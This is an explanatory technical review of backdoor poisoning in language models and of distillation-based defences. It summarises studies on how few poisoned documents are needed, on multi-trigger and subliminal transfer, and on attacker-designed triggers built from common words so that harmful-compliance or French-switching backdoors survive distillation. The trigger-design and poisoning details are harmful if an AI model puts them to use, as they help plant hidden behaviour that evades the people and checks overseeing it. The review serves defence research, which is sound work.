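The push also gets stronger as the answer gets worse. When the model rates the review 0.97 Positive, the reversed ordinary loss, without its constant weight, has a slope of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 with respect to the gap between the two logits. The slope rises to 0.5 when the model is undecided and to 0.97 when it rates the review only 0.03 Positive. Training uses the review again in each of the 50 epochs.

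Trust distillation seems to limit the wider damage, since BeDKD lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by only about one percentage point. The greater danger is probably that the backdoor survives. At a poison rate of 0.1%, 31 of the 32 flagged reviews would be unrelated to the trigger.

The lowest rate Wu and colleagues tested was 5%, on OLID, where ASR for the syntactic trigger fell to 0.14%. If the SST-2 calculation roughly applies to OLID, BeDKD can tolerate about ten clean examples among the 32. It is unknown whether it can also tolerate 22 or 31.

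Checking the flagged reviews by hand also takes longer when poison is rare. A defender would have to read about 800 flagged reviews to find 32 that are actually poisoned at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That is feasible for short film reviews, but legal or medical documents would take much longer.

### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, rather than a fixed share of the data. Low poison rates therefore matter, because a backdoor can be planted even when the poisoned documents are a tiny share of a large dataset. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250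 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They took a rise of 50 to indicate noticeable gibberish, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

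The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

This is bad for detectors with a fixed false alarm rate. Suppose a training set contains 250 poisoned examples and the mapping module's error rates for syntactic triggers apply. The detector would find about 145 of them regardless of the set's size, but false alarms would increase with the amount of clean data. In a set of 10,000, 52% of flagged examples would be poisoned, compared with under 10% in a set of 100,000 and about 1% in a set of a million.

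Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an archaic bird name. Trained on these examples alone, the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 clean examples in which other users get modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples but 7.7% with 100, for the same total amount of data.

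The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour, and gibberish may be one of the easier ones to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 4-billion-parameter agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, over 200 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and then put the model through clean post-training. With a rare string as the trigger, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths. Some of the attack's effect remained even at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

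The results from Souly and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that an attacker must poison 5% of the data, but they don't show that 250 poisoned documents are always enough. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one that switched the model's language.

### Several triggers in one model

The flagged examples may also cover only one of several triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted three name triggers in each of three small language models, using 150 poisoned examples per trigger. Each trigger's ASR was within two points of its ASR when planted alone. Clarke and colleagues trained five backdoors into a single model, each of which made it respond to a different name in a different language.

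BeDKD's detector would find some triggers much more easily than others. Suppose SST-2 contains 3,000 reviews with a rare-word trigger and 200 with a syntactic one, and the detector's error rates for each trigger stay the same. The detector would flag all 3,000 rare-word reviews, about 116 syntactic ones and nearly 900 clean ones. A random sample of 32 flagged reviews would include about 24 with the rare-word trigger, one with the syntactic trigger and seven clean ones. After unlearning, the defender might see the rare-word backdoor disappear and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

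The syntactic backdoor could still weaken if both triggers depend on the same weights. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found signs that similar triggers share weights. When they trained a LLaMA model with "James Bond" as the only trigger, the word "James" by itself had an attack success rate of 42.73%. The rate rose to 70.90% when they added other triggers that the model represents in a similar way. Unlearning one of these names might weaken the others, but a rare word and a sentence pattern have much less in common.

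*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this more directly by planting eight backdoors in each model and removing them one at a time, using the known trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words, so a mix of word and syntax triggers could behave differently. The removal also used ordinary training instead of punish distillation.

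*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) found that existing defences also had trouble with several triggers in image models. For text, *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains a small model to learn the easy links between triggers and labels, so that the main model doesn't learn them. This method doesn't require identifying poisoned examples, and it worked even against a mixture of trigger types, but the defender has to apply it during training.

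A BeDKD defender could instead repeat the whole procedure on the repaired model. If the first round removed the rare-word backdoor, those 3,000 reviews would no longer keep the syntactic ones from being flagged. But by the same calculation, only about four of the next 32 flagged reviews would contain the syntactic trigger, and nearly all the rest would be clean.

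## What a newly trained student inherits from a backdoored teacher

Another defence replaces the poisoned model instead of repairing it. The defender sends the poisoned model many ordinary prompts, trains a different model on its answers, and then discards the original. The prompts must be free of triggers, but they don't need labels, and the defender doesn't have to find any poisoned examples.

Suppose a teacher model refuses every request that contains the rare string "tq". If the defender sends it 3,000 ordinary requests, it answers them much as a model without the backdoor would. A new student trained on those answers never sees the teacher react to "tq", so it has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The same answers also contain no examples that would train the backdoor out of a student that started as a copy of the teacher.

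De Muri and colleagues tested whether students inherit a backdoor by distilling several poisoned versions of Llama 2 Chat into an unpoisoned one, using prompts from Alpaca. The teachers' attack success rate was about 20%, and the students' stayed below 6%. A student could still inherit the backdoor if the teacher's ordinary answers carry traces of it, just as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise the digit 3 from its teacher's outputs on other digits.

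### Partly resetting the poisoned network

An early form of this defence, for image classifiers, uses a student that is only partly new. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, copied the poisoned network and overwrote some of its weights with random values:

W_student = (1 − m) · W_teacher + m · W_random

Here m is 1 for overwritten weights and 0 for the rest. They chose the weights to overwrite at random, 1% of those in the earliest layers and 27% of those in the last two blocks, or about 20% of the whole network. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on 2,500 unlabelled images.

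Overwriting some of the weights in a copy of the teacher forces the copy to relearn what it lost, and distillation on clean images mostly teaches it ordinary behaviour. The choice of layers matters, though. When Pang and colleagues overwrote more of the early layers instead, the attack success rate was slightly lower, but accuracy dropped to 86.30% because the student couldn't recover the basic visual features.

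With the original scheme, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On traffic signs, ASR fell to 0.54%. Neural Attention Distillation, using the same number of images with labels, left ASR at 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and 31.83% on traffic signs.

Pang and colleagues also tried cleaning the CIFAR-10 models with images from other collections. With 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of varied photographs, average ASR was 15.32%, but an attack that blends faint noise into the picture still succeeded 61.75% of the time. With traffic signs, an attack that slightly warps the picture succeeded 83.89% of the time. They suspect that some of the substitute images resembled these triggers and set off the backdoor during distillation. Adding more Tiny-ImageNet images raised the noise attack's ASR. A transfer set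 therefore has to be free of anything the teacher treats as a trigger, which is hard to check when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

A partly reset student may also retain abilities that don't show in its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They distilled the English-only model into two students, the bilingual model and a randomly initialised one. Both students learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When fine-tuned on Korean, however, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialised one learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. If the same is true of backdoors, a student that keeps many of the poisoned weights could have a low ASR and still be easy to poison again.

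### Measuring whether the student learned the same backdoor

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on language models. The test used three teacher-student pairs, each from a single model family: Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters for the teacher, 0.5 billion for the student), Llama 3.2 (3 billion and 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion and 1 billion). The backdoor made the teacher reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to the trigger "tq". The trigger appeared at a random place between words for some teachers and always at the end of the instruction for others. Three training runs for each combination of model family and trigger position produced 18 teachers.

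Each student trained on 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Half of its loss came from the text of the teacher's answers and half from the teacher's next-token probabilities.

A student that refuses when it sees "tq" might have learned the teacher's backdoor, or it might refuse after any odd string. ASR can't distinguish the two. Sumit and colleagues therefore also tested six control strings: "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". They define selectivity as

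S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with the controls. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of the time with "tq" and 51% with the controls, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. A model that refuses every prompt and a model that refuses none both have a selectivity of zero, so the underlying rates matter too.

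When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, student selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every family and both placements. Students also rarely refused triggered prompts, and the highest refusal rate, among the Qwen students, was 2.4%. The argument for the defence predicts these results, although the measurements count only refusals that use the teacher's exact words.

### When a few prompts contain the trigger

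A defender who gathers prompts from the internet or from users may collect some written by an attacker. To test the effect, Sumit and colleagues put the trigger in 150 of the 3,000 prompts (5%). The table shows refusal rates with the trigger and with the controls, followed by selectivity. The last column is for students trained on the same prompts without a teacher, with human-written answers to the clean prompts and the refusal as the answer to the triggered ones.

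| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger / controls | Student, trigger / controls | Teacher selectivity | Student selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 99% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
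| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The backdoor passed to the student in most of these cases. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the students refused at least 95% of the time. Qwen and Llama students became more selective than their teachers, which had refused almost any prompt with an odd ending.

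A randomly placed trigger was harder to learn than one at the end. Sumit and colleagues suggest this is because it appears in 150 different contexts, whereas a trigger at the end always appears in the same one. Selectivity was lower for different reasons in different model families. In Qwen the backdoor mostly failed to transfer, since students refused 16% of prompts with the trigger and 12% of clean prompts. In Gemma the backdoor transferred and became broader.

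Llama and Gemma students learned a trigger at the end of the prompt with little help from the teacher. The 150 poisoned examples taught them to refuse 87% to 93% of triggered prompts, so replacing the teacher with a trustworthy one wouldn't help if the attacker could also write the answers. Qwen students did need the teacher, mainly for its text rather than its probabilities. Those trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of triggered prompts, while those trained without a teacher refused about 10%. Both groups saw the same refusals, so the difference must come from the 2,850 clean answers. The teacher's answers were easier to imitate than the human ones, and Sumit and colleagues suggest that this left the small student more capacity to learn the poisoned examples.

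The student's backdoor also worked only when the trigger was in the same part of the prompt as in the student's training data. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt still refused 44% to 89% of prompts when it appeared in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14%. With the trigger at the end, the students refused 85% to 88%. An auditor who tested only the middle position could wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

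In Qwen, the trigger at the end had a sharp threshold between 60 and 150 triggered prompts:

| Triggered prompts | Refusals with trigger | Refusals with controls | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 60 (2%) | 7.0% | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| 150 (5%) | 95.0% | 43.7% | 0.51 |
| 300 (10%) | 97.9% | 44.4% | 0.54 |

The experiment always used 3,000 prompts in total, so it can't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it is mainly the number. If so, adding clean prompts wouldn't make 150 triggered ones safe. Even 60 triggered prompts aren't safe for every trigger. When Sumit and colleagues used the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate" as the trigger, 60 triggered prompts were enough to make Qwen students refuse 33% of the time with the trigger and 20% of the time with similar sentences.

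These results also rule out prompting the poisoned teacher with inputs from the suspect training set, even if the defender discards the original labels. Some of those inputs contain the trigger, so the teacher would produce the backdoor behavior and the student would train on it.

### Backdoors that pass through the teacher's probabilities

A student can inherit a teacher's tendency to refuse without inheriting its wording. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) planted refusal backdoors in Qwen and Gemma teachers and distilled them on 3,000 prompts that did not contain the full trigger. Every student had an ASR of 0% when only the teacher's exact refusal sentence counted as a success. When a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, the same students had rates of up to 85.5%.

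Mansurov and colleagues compared students trained on number sequences that the teacher had continued with students trained on the teacher's answers to Dolly questions. Students learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities for up to 1,000 possible tokens at each position. The experiment also included teachers trained on GPQA or ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives averages over four students and, for refusals, over four triggers as well.

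| What the student learned from | Gain on GPQA (points) | Gain on ARC (points) | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text | 3.17 | 2.35 | 2.12% |
| Dolly answers, text | 4.81 | 3.16 | 1.31% |
| Number sequences, probabilities | 1.90 | 1.92 | 9.91% |
| Dolly answers, probabilities | 4.81 | 2.50 | 31.03% |

Students refused 2.19% of triggered prompts before distillation. Compared with that baseline, learning from text did not pass on the backdoor, but learning from probabilities did. A trigger made of common words produced the highest refusal rates. With single-token triggers, such as "BadMagic" and "19152", students that learned from probabilities on Dolly still refused 6.5% to 46% of triggered prompts.

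This weakens Sumit and colleagues' result for prompts without triggers. Their students also learned partly from the teacher's probabilities on Dolly prompts, and they counted only the exact refusal sentence. The near-zero selectivity shows that the students didn't learn that sentence, but some may have refused in other words.

Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had no control strings. Some students' refusals described the trigger as a mistake, for example by saying that "BadMagic" isn't valid in a database query. These students may have learned to refuse prompts with any out-of-place word, as Qwen teachers often did in the other experiment. Repeating either experiment with both a refusal judge and control strings would show how much of the original backdoor students inherit.

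The evidence that students gain benchmark knowledge from a teacher's number sequences is mixed. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so a gain of 3.17 points is about six questions, and each student had only one run. A Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 3.54 points from the GPQA teacher's numbers and 2.02 points from the numbers of a teacher not trained on GPQA, a difference of three questions. The same comparison on ARC-Challenge gave 56.31% and 47.44%, which is much stronger evidence.

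Some of the ARC gain may come from learning to answer with a single letter, as the teacher did, rather than from knowing more science. Students can pick up an answer format from unrelated text. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher had learned to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated writing always gave four numbers when tested on this task, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

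Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Training on a benchmark changes the probabilities at many positions, even in unrelated text, whereas a backdoor should change little when its trigger is absent. Small changes can still appear in the probabilities without affecting which words the teacher writes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

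Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model.

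Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights θ. A simplified version runs as follows. Training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance δ, to θ + δ. For some input, let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

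Δ = ε · JᵀJδ

where ε is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is δᵀΔ = ε‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. With different starting weights, the two models have different matrices, and the argument no longer applies.

The same calculation shows why a backdoor should be harder to pass on than a preference for owls. Let b be the part of δ that carries the backdoor. The overlap between the student's step and b is ε(Jb)·(Jδ). If b has no effect on the teacher's outputs for ordinary inputs, then Jb = 0 and the overlap is zero. A completely dormant backdoor therefore wouldn't pass to the student in this way, but one that slightly changes ordinary outputs could.

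Some backdoors pass from teacher to student through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher, using the teacher's next-token probabilities. The sequences contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names or no names. They also responded to female names that the teacher hadn't trained on, so they had learned something about female names as a category.

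The researchers made transfer easier in ways a defender would not. They kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and trained only added weights in the attention layers. Results ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across runs. A student that learned from the numbers alone, without the probabilities, needed millions of sequences and reached 17.0% at its best and 8.5% at the end of training. The trigger, a female name, is also far more common than "tq", so the backdoor may have affected the teacher's ordinary outputs more.

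A student inherits a general weakness more easily than a backdoor with a rare trigger. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a model's refusals of harmful requests by altering its internal activations. They trained students from the same base model on the text of the altered model's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered model. For Llama 2, the figures were 97%, 33% and 2%. Distillation on harmless prompts could therefore remove a backdoor but still produce an unsafe student if the attacker has also weakened the teacher's refusals in general.

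### Choosing the student

These results are a reason to choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained another copy of its base model on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, about the same as before training.

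Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's doesn't fully prevent transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small models through number sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the prompts cover a broad range of topics. A defender needs such broad prompts to preserve a general assistant's abilities.

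Using a different model for the student than for the teacher helped less consistently when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names, even though those names never appeared in the text. When the researchers removed those probabilities from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

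Training on the teacher's written answers seems safer than matching its probabilities, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Pang and colleagues trained student image models on only the teacher's top label instead of its probabilities, average accuracy fell from 91.59% to 90.50%, and the attack success rate fell from 3.74% to 2.77%. Training on written answers also works when the teacher and student have different vocabularies.

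Filtering the answers for hidden signals is less promising. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), much of the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and masking those positions mostly prevents it. But a defender would need a version of the teacher without the trait to find those positions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models.

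Choosing a student from another developer also protects against a backdoor that an attacker planted during pretraining. Developers often train models in the same family on much the same text, so a smaller model from the poisoned model's family could have the backdoor before distillation begins.

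## Triggers that survive distillation on clean prompts

Distilling on clean prompts is a weaker defence against an attacker who expects it. They can build the trigger from words that appear in ordinary prompts, so even a clean transfer set contains traces of the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues tested six backdoors built without distillation in mind, and then one designed to survive it.

### Six existing backdoors

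De Muri and colleagues used six poisoned versions of Llama 2 Chat as teachers and distilled each into an unpoisoned version on Alpaca prompts. The students learned from the teachers' next-token probabilities. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model fully complied with.

| Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
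| "BadMagic" | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All three of these together | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| "SUDO" | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Every student's attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 6%. In half the cases the trigger didn't raise compliance at all, and the largest rise was three percentage points, or nine requests out of 300. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the trigger words, since only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions contain any of them.

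Five of the six teachers in the table responded to their trigger less than 40% of the time, so they had little backdoor behaviour to pass on, and "SUDO" is the only strong test. Mansurov and colleagues used teachers that responded to "BadMagic" at least 98.5% of the time, and their students inherited part of that behaviour from the teachers' probabilities.

The type of backdoor behaviour may also matter. A general instruction set presumably contains few harmful requests, so little of the student's training data shows how readily its teacher complies with them. The low figures in the table may therefore be due as much to weak teachers and an unsuitable transfer set as to the rarity of the trigger words.

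### How common words carry the signal

De Muri and colleagues designed a trigger to survive distillation by combining several words that are each common but rarely appear together. For Alpaca, the words were "following", "given" and "sentence". Each appears in 7% to 10% of the 52,000 instructions, but only 128 instructions contain all three. The teacher therefore answers nearly every prompt normally.

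When a trigger consists of several words, each word on its own slightly raises the probability the teacher gives to the attacker's output, but the output is still far too unlikely to appear in the teacher's text. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns these small increases, and they can add up when all the trigger words appear together.

In a made-up example, a backdoor makes the teacher answer in French when a prompt contains all three trigger words. On an ordinary English prompt, the teacher starts its answer in French with a probability of 0.01%. One trigger word raises the probability to 0.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 20. If the student learns a separate 20-fold increase for each word, three words multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, from 0.0001 to 0.8. The student would then answer in French on 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of prompts with all three words, even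 if it had never seen such a prompt in training.

A real network may not combine the trigger words so neatly, but an experiment with modified versions of Alpaca supports the general idea. De Muri and colleagues first removed every prompt that contained a trigger word, then put these prompts back in stages. The more they restored, the more of the backdoor passed to the student. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one trigger word, not from the 128 prompts with all three.

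In the made-up example, two trigger words would give a 4% chance of an answer in French. A student might therefore respond to part of the trigger more often than its teacher does. De Muri and colleagues measured the false trigger rate (FTR) only on prompts with no added trigger words, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happens.

### How much of the backdoor passes on

De Muri and colleagues tested two behaviours, complying with harmful requests ("jailbreaking") and answering in French. All the students in the next table learned from Alpaca prompts, and the attacker had prepared the trigger for Alpaca. The last column is the ASR minus the FTR, which is the part of the ASR that depends on the trigger.

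| Behaviour | Teacher → student | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 96.3 | 25.3 | 5.1 | 20.2 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| Jailbreaking | Llama 2 → Mistral | 98.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | −0.4 |
| French | Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 89.8 | 62.8 | 1.9 | 60.9 |
| French | Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9 | 49.7 | 1.7 | 48.0 |
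| French | Llama 2 → Mistral | 89.8 | 68.6 | 3.3 | 65.3 |

The Qwen student had the highest jailbreaking rate, 63.3%, but it also complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, so much of that rate reflects a general loss of safety training. The trigger had no effect on the Mistral student's compliance. Only the Llama 2 student had a jailbreaking backdoor that was both clear and reasonably well hidden, and it worked about a quarter of the time.

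The switch to French transferred far more cleanly. Any prompt can reveal a teacher's slight lean towards French, whereas harmless prompts reveal little about how it would treat harmful ones. That would explain the gap, although De Muri and colleagues didn't test this.

The highest French figure came from a teacher and student made by different developers. Choosing a student from another family reduces the transfer of traits through unrelated data, but it evidently does not reliably protect against this kind of trigger. The signal depends on particular words in the prompts, which any student can learn to associate with French.

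In ordinary safety tests, the student of a poisoned teacher could even appear safer than the student of a clean one. De Muri and colleagues also distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B. Without the trigger, the poisoned teacher's student complied with 1.9% of harmful requests, compared with about 10% for the clean teacher's student. The poisoned teacher had been trained on many examples of refusing such requests. With the trigger, its student complied with 23.9%.

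An attacker can also prepare for several transfer sets at once. The jailbreaking ASR was highest, at 59.9% with an FTR of 6.4%, when the attacker had prepared for ShareGPT (real conversations with ChatGPT), Alpaca and CodeAlpaca (programming tasks), and the student had learned from ShareGPT. The French version peaked in the same setting, at 67.9% with an FTR of 3.3%. De Muri and colleagues inserted the words for all the expected datasets into each prompt, so the triggers were longer than three words, which may account for some of the increase.

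### Can a defender use what weakens the transfer?

A defender who knew the trigger words could drop every prompt that contains one. For the Alpaca trigger, this would remove at most about a quarter of the prompts. Without knowing the words, the defender would have to drop every prompt that contains any plausible candidate. The attacker can choose from hundreds of common words, so this would leave almost nothing to train on.

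The transfer is also weaker when the defender uses a different dataset from the one the attacker expects. The next table shows results for the Llama 3 models with the trigger prepared for Alpaca. The first column of numbers gives the total number of times the three words appear per 100 prompts, calculated from the counts that De Muri and colleagues report. The other columns give the student's ASR, with the FTR in brackets.

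| Transfer set | Trigger words per 100 prompts | Jailbreaking | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 27 | 23.9 (1.9) | 62.8 (1.9) |
| CodeAlpaca | 33 | 8.9 (2.3) | 50.2 (1.9) |
| ShareGPT | 11 | 7.8 (2.2) | 13.4 (3.5) |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 9 | 24.0 (15.8) | 10.6 (0.2) |

For French, transfer is much stronger in the two sets where the words are common. The jailbreaking figure for mathematics problems mostly reflects lost safety training, since even a clean teacher's student complied with about 20% of harmful requests after distillation on that set. (The French figures for Alpaca match those for the Llama 2 pair to the decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

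This gives a defender some reason to avoid well-known public datasets and use prompts that the attacker couldn't have predicted. But this protection is unreliable, because common English words appear almost everywhere, and the French backdoor still reached 50.2% through programming tasks that the attacker hadn't prepared for. A narrow transfer set can keep the rate lower, but the student learns less from it.

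The student's training settings also affect how much of the backdoor survives. With full training, cutting the learning rate to a quarter lowered the French ASR from 64.0% to 28.1%, with no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The same change made the jailbreaking student worse, complying with 31.6% of harmful requests without any trigger. With LoRA, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the jailbreaking ASR from 22.9% to 48.2%.

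De Muri and colleagues tested no defences. A defender could replace words in the prompts with random synonyms, so that no single word appears often enough to carry much signal. The backdoor can pass to the student only if single words shift the teacher's probabilities, so a defender could also add common words to a set of prompts one at a time and check whether several of them make the same odd output more likely. This check would be much easier if the backdoor's behaviour is a switch to French than if it is something the defender hasn't thought of.

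### Earlier attacks on image and text classifiers

Ge and colleagues introduced backdoors designed to survive distillation in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021), which targeted image classifiers. In their method, the attacker simulates distillation with a stand-in student before releasing the teacher. Cheng, Wu and colleagues adapted the method to text classifiers in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024).

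Cheng and colleagues tested their attack on BERT, GPT-2 and OPT models across five tasks, including film reviews and news topics. The attack success rate was at least 98% in the teachers and ranged from 60% to 99.8% in the students after distillation on clean text. In a comparison on product reviews, the success rate of ordinary word and sentence triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which dataset the defender will use, which is more than De Muri and colleagues need to assume.

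It is also unclear how much of this is a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that their triggers still worked when the teacher was clean. For product reviews, the trigger was the pair "bonus" and "faster", and both words already suggest a happy customer. A classifier can learn to rely on such words from ordinary reviews, so cleaning or replacing the teacher wouldn't remove that weakness.

*BackWeak* makes the same objection to Ge and colleagues' image attack, after re-implementing the attack with a less visible trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made a clean teacher choose the attacker's label for 94.41% of images, and it worked slightly more often on that teacher's students. On ImageNet-50, which has 50 classes of larger photographs, the trigger had almost no effect on clean models. But planting the backdoor on this dataset cut the teacher's accuracy from 74.09% to 27.34%, and few people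 would distil from such a poor model. *BackWeak* presents a competing attack, so its re-implementation may understate how well the older attack works.

The trigger in *BackWeak* has little effect on clean models. In the main CIFAR-10 test, clean models assigned the attacker's label to at most 5% of triggered images, while students of a poisoned teacher assigned it to 93% to 99%, even though the attacker and the defender used separate halves of the data. With a different type of teacher network, clean models assigned it to 10% to 12%. On ImageNet-50, the students' attack success rate (ASR) was 70% to 81%. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities and from correct labels, and their architectures differed from the teacher's.

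The paper attributes this to slight shifts in the teacher's outputs on clean images, similar to those that single trigger words cause in text. A version of the backdoor that was less entangled with ordinary classification worked every time in the teacher but only 3.64% of the time in the student. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

A defender with correct labels can reduce this kind of transfer with little loss of accuracy. When the teacher's probabilities made up half of the student's loss on CIFAR-10, ASR was 97.43% and accuracy 89.75%. When they made up a tenth, ASR was 18.51% and accuracy 90.11%. Lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 also cut ASR, to 21.09%, because a high temperature magnifies the small probabilities that transmit the backdoor. But both changes make the student rely less on the information the teacher provides beyond the labels, and that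 information is usually the reason for distilling.

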